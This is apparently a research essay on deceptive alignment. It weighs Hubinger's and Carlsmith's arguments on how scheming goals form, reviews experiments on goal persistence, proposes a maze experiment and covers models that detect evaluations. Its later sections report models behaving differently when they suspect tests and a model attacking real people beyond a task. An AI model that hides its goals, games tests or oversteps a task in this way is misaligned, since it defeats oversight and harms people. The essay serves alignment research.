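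A commenter on Hubinger's *Sticky goals* (2022), a follow-up post, objected that a deceptively aligned model also has to work out what the developers want, and that an aligned model could use the same procedure and take the result as its goal. Hubinger answered that the necessary facts are part of the picture of the world that every model has. After a conversation with him, the commenter accepted this, on the assumption that the stored picture is very simple and the model derives almost everything else as it runs. That assumption fits language models poorly because they store a great deal about what people want, so a goal that points to this knowledge could be simple to specify.

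Speed favours the aligned models, because a deceptively aligned one has to reason each time that behaving well serves its goal. Hubinger expects this to help little. In a translation experiment he cites, the smallest models that fitted the training data did worst on new data, so developers have good reason not to favour minimal computation. Carlsmith (2023), in *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes*, instead thinks that the deceptive model's extra computation probably matters more than its advantage in simplicity, though perhaps neither matters much.

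### The evidence on each side

Hubinger's evidence for high path dependence includes the hundred BERTs that performed alike on ordinary examples but differently on HANS. He also cites reinforcement learning runs with identical settings, some of which learned the task while others learned almost nothing. But his definition of path dependence covers only runs that end with the same behaviour in training, so it excludes a run that never learned the task.

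He cites grokking, where the network eventually finds the general rule whatever it was doing before, and research by Mingard and others as evidence for low path dependence. In 2022 he leaned slightly towards the view that path dependence is low.

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared two ways of finding a network that fits its training data: ordinary training, and drawing random weights until a network fits. The second method would take far too long, so they estimated its results with Gaussian processes, an approximation that becomes exact for infinitely wide layers.

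They used tasks with two possible answers, and identified a function f by the answers it gives on a fixed set of training and test inputs. If f fits the training data S, the probability that random drawing produces it is

P_B(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

P(f) is the chance that random weights compute f, and P(S) is the chance that they compute any function that fits S. To find the corresponding probability for ordinary training, the researchers trained between 10,000 and a million networks per experiment and counted how often each function appeared. They normally stopped training each network as soon as it classified all the training data correctly.

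The two sets of probabilities agreed closely across several architectures, optimizers and datasets, including handwritten digits and film reviews. The probabilities from random drawing varied by hundreds of orders of magnitude and were much higher for simple functions that made few errors. Optimizer and batch size made smaller differences. Mingard and colleagues concluded that networks generalize well mainly because most settings of their weights that fit the data compute simple functions, and not because of anything special about gradient descent.

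This supports Hubinger's low case less than it appears to. Suppose that 90 per cent of the random networks that fit some training data follow the coin and 10 per cent follow the wall. If training behaves like random drawing, about 90 per cent of trained networks will follow the coin, but a developer with a single run could still get either kind. So the two methods can agree closely even if trained networks vary as the BERTs did. Simplicity decides the outcome only if one kind of solution also has nearly all the probability.

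Nor do the experiments date anything. They average over both the starting weights and the noise in training, so the starting weights might settle which function a network learns, or the last few steps might. C(t), the share of the variation in finished goals that a checkpoint accounts for, could be 1 at the start or close to 0 until near the end. The test inputs also came from the same datasets as the training inputs, while Hubinger's question is about behaviour in new situations. (Mingard and colleagues do use the phrase "basin of attraction", but for the set of starting weights from which training reaches a given function, which is not a loss basin.)

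Later work has qualified the result. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) reports that widening a network improved generalization under gradient descent but made little difference to randomly drawn networks, so gradient descent adds its own bias. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that drawing networks at random does worse than gradient descent for some wide networks, and that added depth can remove the need for gradient descent. How much gradient descent contributes to generalization seems to depend on the network's width and depth, which makes it hard to extend any of these results to large language models.

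### Where basin commitment enters

Hubinger defines path dependence by how runs behave away from the training data, so his definition makes no use of basins.

In the high path-dependence case, the most important step comes after the model has learned its first proxies. An image classifier that commits to a basin in the first few per cent of training does so at about the stage when the model Hubinger describes is still learning proxies. Gradient descent could later replace all of them without moving the network out of its basin, just as training on one new example reversed the two-weight network's answer. So instead of early basin commitment, this version of the argument requires the model to understand its training before its proxies are perfect, gradient descent to extend the proxies rather than replace them, and the resulting goal to last.

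Hubinger himself calls it "quite unclear" in *Sticky goals* whether gradient descent would extend the proxies or replace them. He proposes a test in Minecraft in which researchers would train an agent to build houses out of diamonds, then reward it only for collecting diamonds in places where it can't build, and finally let it act without reward. If it went back to building houses, it had probably been collecting diamonds as a means to its old goal. One commenter was willing to bet 10 to 1 that the agent would mostly not build. Another suspected that such an agent would be too poor at planning for the test to reveal much.

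Of the experiments described so far, Brown and Young's comes closest to this test. Their maze agents kept valuing blue diamonds after later training on red crosses. But reaching a red cross didn't help an agent reach a blue diamond, so the experiment can't show whether an agent would pursue a new objective for the sake of an old goal.

The last requirement may also fail, because training can stop correcting a goal without holding it in place. Noise, weight decay or a later stage of training could still move the goal, as in the two-weight network.

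When path dependence is low, early commitment to a basin doesn't weaken the argument as long as every basin leads to the same goal. Runs might settle into thousands of basins that differ only in neuron order. Settling early into basins with different goals would undermine the argument, because something other than simplicity would then determine which goal a network ends up with.

The table sets out the four combinations. A goal counts as early if someone could predict the finished goal from an early checkpoint. If simplicity determines the goal, the goal is overdetermined, so "late" in the last column means only that it takes shape late.

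| Basin | Goal | If the path matters | If simplicity decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Early | Deception is possible if an early proxy survives and becomes long-term. A good goal could survive in the same way. | The argument holds if all runs form the same goal, and fails if they form different ones. |
| Early | Late | Gradient descent may extend or replace the proxies inside the basin, after an early check has missed the outcome. | The argument holds if all runs reach the same goal eventually, much as networks reach the general rule in grokking. |
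| Late | Early | An early proxy may survive while the network is still free to end in different basins. | The argument holds if the basins still open to the network all contain the same goal. |
| Late | Late | Deception is still possible, but the early proxies reveal little about the final goal. | The argument holds if all runs reach the same goal, whichever basin they end in. |

Whether a network commits to a basin early or late doesn't decide either argument in any of these cases. But it matters to a developer when the network's goals are settled. Hubinger recommends examining and correcting a model's proxies early, before a deceptively aligned model could hide them. This would work best if the early proxies last.

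### Goals before awareness, or after

Sceptics of Hubinger's argument reply that language models probably learn in a safer order. Pretraining on human writing teaches a model what following instructions means, and what people consider ethical, before any training gives it goals of its own. The model therefore already has a concept of what the developers want when fine-tuning makes it pursue goals. Aiming at that concept gives better results than aiming at a proxy, so gradient descent does not favour building a separate proxy.

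Even a model that acquired a proxy would probably have only short-term goals at first. It would have no reason to hide the proxy, and training examples on which the proxy gave poor results would correct it. On this view, deceptive alignment requires a misaligned long-term goal to form before the model understands the objective, or at about the same time. The sceptics consider that unlikely, because gradient descent improves results on the current batch and does not reward gains in later episodes (an episode is a single attempt at a task).

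They add that deception brings no benefit unless the model has both situational awareness and long-term goals, so when it has neither, a small increase in one wouldn't improve results. Hubinger answers that situational awareness is useful for other reasons. A model that acts in the world plans better if it knows what it is, so awareness could grow before the model has any reason to deceive.

The two sides agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Like the sceptics, Hubinger guesses that pretraining alone won't produce deception, since predicting text is a simple objective, and worries more about later training on something like human approval. Both sides may also be right about the order in which understanding and goals develop, if pretraining teaches a model both what people want and how training works. The model would then understand the objective before it had goals, as the sceptics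 say, and understand its training before it had perfect proxies, as Hubinger says. That would leave open the question in *Sticky goals* of whether gradient descent would then more easily install a pointer or extend a proxy.

Carlsmith, who calls deceptively aligned models schemers, describes two ways they could arise. In the first, a long-term goal forms for reasons unrelated to deception. If it forms before the model has situational awareness, developers have time to train it away. Carlsmith notes that this may be hard to rely on, because developers might not think of every bad goal to test for, might not know when awareness begins, and might find that a pretrained model is nearly aware already. A long-term goal could also form after awareness, perhaps when the model reflects on its goals.

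In the second case, gradient descent creates the long-term goal because deception improves results, as in Hubinger's step 5. Carlsmith objects that gradient descent moves in small steps, so it can't jump from "gold coins in this episode" to "gold coins for ever". Each small extension of the goal's time horizon would have to improve results a little.

A small example shows when that could happen. Suppose that doing what the developers want costs a model c coins now but lets it collect 100 coins after training, and that it values those later coins at a fraction λ of present ones. At first λ is zero. If the model always takes the better option, it cooperates only when 100λ is greater than c. With c = 1, raising λ from 0 to 0.005 changes nothing, and gradient descent has no slope to follow. But suppose its choices are partly random, and it cooperates with probability

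p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(100λ − c)))

The same increase in λ now raises p from 0.27 to 0.38, a change that training could easily respond to. If cooperating costs 10 coins, p rises only from about 0.00005 to 0.00007. Carlsmith's objection is therefore strong when deception is worthwhile only after a large change in the goal, and weak when the model already cooperates some of the time. Carlsmith doesn't regard it as conclusive either.

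If small steps can lead to deception, the next question is which well-performing goal is closest to the model's current one. Many long-term goals would motivate deception, so one may well be close. Carlsmith compares this to living near ten Mexican restaurants and a hundred Chinese ones, where the nearest is probably Chinese. But earlier training has already pushed the model towards what the developers want. A model that collects round gold things might need only a small correction to collect gold coins. That correction would be easier still by comparison if the model's "goal" is a tangle of habits that all concern the current episode, because gradient descent would have to redirect the whole tangle towards a distant end to produce deception.

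Carlsmith also points out that Hubinger's three kinds of model leave out one that simply seeks reward in the current episode. Once such a model understood its training, it would do at least as well as a deceptively aligned model. Hubinger had told a questioner that models were unlikely to care about the reward signal itself, because the signal is complicated to specify and because developers could tamper with it in training to expose any model that cared about it.

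According to Carlsmith, discussions of scheming usually assume that a schemer appears fairly early and then locks itself in. A model might do this through its own behavior in training, a possibility that *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes in general terms. Locking itself in this way would not require a loss barrier.

### The debate since 2025

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes undesirable long-term goals that arise through misgeneralization as the most uncertain of the factors that could lead to deceptive alignment. It adds that a system might have harmless short-term goals in most contexts and long-term goals in others. A single early test could then predict the finished system's goal correctly in one context and wrongly in another.

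Some training methods may work against goals that reach beyond an episode. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on episode or beyond episode* discusses confessions, in which a model finishes a task and then earns reward in a separate episode for an honest account of what it did. A model that wanted reward across all episodes might hide a trick it had used so that developers wouldn't block it, and would then score worse on the confession. A long-term goal therefore doesn't automatically bring the best training results, at least where the training contains such a conflict.

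Situational awareness, by contrast, may develop as reasoning improves. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026), a conceptual paper, imagines a model that knows how systems trained on human feedback tend to answer, notices that it answers the same way, and concludes that it probably had such training. The paper presents this as deduction, but it is a guess at the most likely explanation, since other training could produce the same answers. If better reasoning does lead to situational awareness, training on mathematics and code could hasten it even without any text about AI, and developers would have less time to correct proxies before the model became aware.

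The kind of model that Carlsmith found missing has also become more prominent. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misalignment of current models as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly like a drive to do well in training and evaluations. It describes models with this drive as safer in many ways than classic schemers. A model could acquire the drive after learning how developers score its work, so the drive would not have to develop from a proxy that the model picked up early.

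*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* discusses an approach that predicts an AI's motivations from how well they would fare in training. It stresses that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on the motive. It also describes the effect of reflection as the most important thing the approach leaves out. If a model works out what it wants by reflecting, its goal might not be settled until after training has ended.

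## Which measurements on weights could bear on goal formation

Many networks would commit to a basin early whether their goals formed early or late, so early basin commitment is weak evidence about goals. Bayes' rule shows how weak. Suppose that early basin commitment is 95 per cent likely when goals form early and 90 per cent likely when they form late. The ratio of these likelihoods is about 1.06. Someone who was 50 per cent confident that goals form early should, on learning of the early basin, raise that confidence to

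(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 0.51

These numbers are only illustrative, but there is some reason to think that networks often commit to a basin early even when their goals form late. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that fine-tuning usually changes the weights so little that copies of a pretrained model stay in its basin. Yet Bhatia and colleagues saw models' stances on immigration change during fine-tuning.

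A defender of the inference might lower the 90 per cent to 50, which would raise the ratio to 1.9 and confidence to 66 per cent. Justifying the 50 per cent figure would require runs in which goals formed late and the network often committed to its basin late too, but there appear to be no published experiments that measure when both happened in the same runs.

With the original numbers, a late basin would be more informative than an early one. It would be 5 per cent likely if goals form early and 10 per cent if they form late, so seeing one would lower confidence in early goal formation from 50 to 33 per cent. The most useful measurement would have a result that is likely if goals form at one time and unlikely if they form at the other. If a result were 80 per cent likely with early goals and 10 per cent with late ones, seeing it would raise that confidence from 50 to 89 per cent.

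### A ranking

The table ranks six measurements from least to most informative about whether a goal has formed and will last. Some combine weights with behaviour or activations, because we can't tell from weights alone what a system will choose.

| Measurement | What it could show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Loss barrier on the training data | Whether two runs ended in the same basin | Nearly everything about their goals |
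| Loss barrier on data where candidate goals disagree | Whether the loss on those cases rises between two models | Which goal each model has |
| Local learning coefficient | When a run moved to a more complex solution | What the new solution aims at |
| Goal readout along the line between two models | Whether one basin contains several goals | When each goal formed |
| Internal directions for values or traits, followed across checkpoints | When a model could represent a disposition | Whether the model acts on it |
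| Amount of later training needed to reverse a goal | How well the goal resists change | Whether it formed early |

### Between two finished models

Measuring the barrier on data where the candidate goals disagree sounds like an obvious improvement, and Lubana and colleagues measured barriers on altered pictures. But the barrier can still be zero when two models want opposite things. The two-weight network discussed earlier is an example. The weights (1, 0) follow the coin and (0, 1) follow the wall, and on the input (1, −1) the two disagree. At a point α of the way from the wall-follower to the coin-follower, the output on that input is 2α − 1. If the desired output is 1, the loss is

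½(2α − 2)² = 2(1 − α)²

The loss falls smoothly from 2 at the wall-follower to 0 at the coin-follower, so the barrier between them is zero even though the two networks move in opposite directions. The losses at the two ends do show this difference, but anyone could measure them by testing each model's behaviour.

A barrier can also appear without any difference in goals. According to the merging survey, Jordan and colleagues found that apparent barriers often come from mismatched activation statistics, and that rescaling the activations can remove them.

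The goal readout along the line is more informative. In the two-weight network, the output on the disputed input changes sign at α = ½, while the training loss stays at zero along the whole line. Together, these two measurements would show that one basin contains both goals.

Gröger and colleagues took a similar measurement with their small add-ons to language models. The trained behaviour survived on the lines between add-ons. As a control, they moved the same distance in a random direction, and none of it survived, so the behaviour doesn't withstand just any change of that size. However, the add-ons at both ends of each line had learned the same behaviour, and a test of goals would need add-ons with rival goals.

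Such a test would also have to check competence. If a mixture of two maze agents wandered at random, it might reach each object about equally often and seem to have a balanced preference. Brown and Young recorded how often an agent reached neither object within 200 steps, which would help detect such wandering.

### A change of aim that shows in the weights

In an experiment reported in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) connected a measurement on weights to a change in what agents seek. They estimated the agents' local learning coefficient throughout training. As ε shrinks, the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of a solution's own loss shrinks roughly as ε^λ, and λ is the coefficient. A low λ means that many nearby settings do almost as well, which the theory treats as a mark of a simple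 solution. For the loss, they used regret, the gap between an agent's expected reward and the best possible.

The agents looked for cheese in an open 11-by-11 grid. In 40 per cent of episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere. Agents typically went through three phases, and the coefficient rose sharply at each change between phases. The averages below come from 25 runs, with settings chosen so that as many runs as possible went through all three phases.

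| Behaviour | Average coefficient |
|---|---|
| Moves up or left at random | 28 |
| Heads for the corner, collecting cheese that lies on the way | 126 |
| Goes straight to the cheese | 329 |

A developer who examined such an agent in the middle phase would have found it seeking the corner and wrongly concluded that the finished agent would do the same.

The theory also estimates how long the simpler solution should last. An idealized learner prefers it until the number of episodes n satisfies

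n / ln n = Δλ / ΔG

where Δλ is the difference between the two coefficients and ΔG is the extra regret of the simpler solution. Here Δλ is about 203. If seeking the corner cost 0.01 of reward per episode, the switch would come at about 250,000 episodes. If it cost 0.001, the switch would come at about 3 million. The less a proxy costs in training, the longer it should last, and a proxy that costs nothing should last indefinitely. Agents trained with the cheese always in the corner do keep seeking the corner. But this calculation describes an idealized Bayesian learner, and Elliott and colleagues say that its exact relation to gradient descent is still unknown.

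The coefficient also can't be used to identify which goal an agent has. Two equally complex solutions would have the same coefficient even if one made the agent seek cheese and the other made it avoid cheese. During the last phase, the estimated coefficient gradually fell while the agents' behaviour hardly changed, so a change in the coefficient doesn't always mean a change in what the agent seeks.

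### Directions inside the model

Researchers can also look for a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to something like a value. *The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) describes one such direction, but it uses "value" in the reinforcement learning sense of how well things are expected to go from here.

The axis for Qwen3-8B, an open language model, comes from 300 artificial conversations. In each, an assistant rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and the user replies to each attempt with +1 or −1. The axis is computed from the next paragraph the assistant writes after discovering the rule, by subtracting the average activations before the point where the paragraph satisfies the rule from the average after it.

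The resulting axis tracks the model's confidence that it is succeeding. On mathematics problems, activations lay further along the axis when Qwen judged its answer to be correct. Pushing them further along made the model reconsider less often, and pushing them back had the opposite effect. Training models to pick a certain word from a list increased the share of trials in which that word scored highest on the axis from 21 to 36.2 per cent. But raising a word's score in the user's message did not make the model choose it more often, which suggests that the axis reflects the model's confidence in what it is doing, not how desirable the word is.

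Two models with opposite goals could therefore score equally high on the axis while each was succeeding. The axis might still help identify a goal indirectly. Researchers could start a model on a course of action that serves one candidate goal and harms another, then see whether the model's score rises or falls. This would work only if the axis responds to the model's own goal even when that goal conflicts with the task in the prompt.

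In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) tracked directions in activations for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour across 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3, an open model with seven billion weights. For each trait, they had the model write about a character with the trait and a character with the opposite one, then subtracted the average activations for the second set of texts from those for the first. Adding the resulting direction, called a persona vector, to the model's activations should make the trait stronger.

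Usable persona vectors appeared within the first 0.22 per cent of pretraining. They may have existed earlier, but the method can't find them until the model can write coherently. Vectors from early checkpoints also strengthened the corresponding traits in the finished model.

But the vectors kept changing. The earliest had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with their final versions. The texts about evil characters became more sadistic as pretraining continued, and the vector for humour barely worked even at the end. In a second model, Apertus, vectors for evil taken before 13 trillion tokens of pretraining had almost no effect on the finished model.

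Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining sets the persona and later training only adjusts how strongly it is expressed. But a model's goals may depend on that strength. A model can represent an evil character well enough to write one into a story without being disposed to act like one, so two models could share the same vector for evil while only one of them behaved badly. Early persona vectors are therefore evidence that the available dispositions form early, but they don't show which ones the model will act on. Similarly, Mini and colleagues' cheese channels marked where the cheese was without determining whether the agent would go there. Persona vectors would be better evidence of commitment if their strength in an early checkpoint, without any steering, predicted which finished copies would behave badly.

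### Trying to reverse the goal

Training a model towards a different goal directly tests whether its current goal will last. The number of steps needed means little by itself, because it depends on settings such as the learning rate. When the two-weight network trains on the disputed input, its answer changes sign after 4 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 and after 35 steps at 0.01. Researchers would need to give exactly the same training to a control model that never had the old goal, and compare how many steps each model takes to adopt the new one.

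The new training must also penalize the old goal, because Brown and Young showed only that an agent's goal can persist when training neither rewards nor penalizes it.

### The missing experiment

None of these measurements can show when a goal became settled unless researchers apply it to branched training runs. The missing experiment would combine Kwok and colleagues' branching procedure with Brown and Young's test of preferences. Maze agents are a good place to start because they are cheap to train and easy to test:

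1. Train ten agents from different random seeds to reach red rings. Save checkpoints at 0, 1, 5, 20 and 50 per cent of training.
2. Make four copies of every checkpoint and finish their training with different noise. This gives 200 finished agents.
3. Measure the barrier between copies of the same checkpoint, using regret on a fixed set of training mazes. Then put each agent in mazes containing a red cross and a blue ring, and record how often it goes to the red object. This frequency is the goal readout, g.
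4. Train one copy of each finished agent to reach black diamonds with nothing else in the maze, and another to reach blue rings with red crosses as distractors. The black diamonds leave the choice between red objects and rings untested, while the distractors work against a preference for red.
5. Measure g again, along with the barrier between each agent before and after this later training.

The experiment would need 600 agents, about twice as many as Brown and Young trained. A pilot study should check that different seeds lead to different preferences. If training produces the same preference whatever the seed, there would be no variation to explain, and another training object might work better.

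The researchers could then compare the time of basin commitment with C(t), the share of the variation in final goals that a checkpoint accounts for. With only four copies per checkpoint, they would have to correct C(t) for chance differences between the checkpoints' averages, which would raise it to about 0.2 even if the checkpoints had no influence on final goals.

A more serious problem is that copies made later have less time to diverge, so the barriers between them are smaller and their goals are more alike even if the basin doesn't influence the goal. It would help to give every copy the full number of training steps, as in Frankle and colleagues' control, and to compare pairs of copies from the same checkpoint, some with a barrier between them and some without. Researchers could also lengthen the learning-rate warm-up, which made Kwok and colleagues' image classifiers more stable. If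 this made networks commit to a basin earlier, researchers could check whether they also committed to a goal earlier.

| Comparison | Supports the inference | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | C(t) approaches 1 when copies begin to share a basin, and the two move together when the warm-up changes | C(t) stays low long after copies share a basin |
| Pairs from one checkpoint | Pairs without a barrier have more similar goals | Pairs without a barrier differ as much as the others |
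| Later training | The goal lasts while the agent stays in its basin | The goal reverses with no barrier on the original mazes |

If C(t) approached 1 well before copies shared a basin, goals would form early, but the basin would not explain why. A single nudge like the one Kwok and colleagues used could help locate when goals form. They confirmed that training unstable to one nudge is also unstable to ordinary noise, so if a tiny nudge at some checkpoint changed the finished goal, ordinary noise would probably change it too.

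A clear result in mazes would not settle the question for language models. Repeating the experiment from early in pretraining would be expensive, but a research group could start from the public OLMo-3 checkpoints, branch training only at the fine-tuning stage, and compare the resulting models' choices in unfamiliar situations.

### When the model suspects a test

Unlike a maze agent, a language model can suspect that someone is testing it, and it may behave differently as a result. Researchers can look for signs of this in the model's written reasoning, but such oversight is getting harder. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models before their release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports evidence from these tests that several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening.

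A model that suspects it is being tested may not act on that suspicion. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of its model Claude Mythos 5.2, in which an investigator examined the model's internal activity. This evidence linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

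OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models, perhaps surprisingly, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives figures from the underlying study, in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared six models. In their reasoning, the models mentioned being tested in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test cases and 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real ones. Their success rates were 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower in the test. Their guesses about the test's purpose seemed to matter most. They succeeded in 61.3 per cent of attempts when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8 per cent when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions.

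Test awareness could hide real differences between goals. Suppose one model chooses the intended outcome 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent when they don't suspect a test, but both always choose it when they do. If they suspected a test in 95 per cent of cases, their measured frequencies would be 99.5 and 95.5 per cent. The difference would shrink from 80 percentage points to 4, and the variance between the two models from 0.16 to 0.0004. With 100 tests per model, sampling noise would add a variance of about 0.00024, more than half the remaining variance between the models. The researchers might conclude that both models had the same goal. This is a worst case, since models don't always change their behaviour when they suspect a test.

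Following one run over time can also mislead, because a model that learns to recognize tests halfway through training could change its measured choices while its goal stays the same. Branching reduces this problem, because it compares finished copies that are probably about equally good at spotting a test. In OpenAI's results, models that did better in the test still tended to do better in real use, which is somewhat encouraging. A readout that gets the absolute level wrong may therefore still rank copies correctly, although six models are too few to rely on.

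A model's bad behaviour can be informative even when it suspects a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the task during one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations. In simulated replications, the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model says it believes the situation is simulated.
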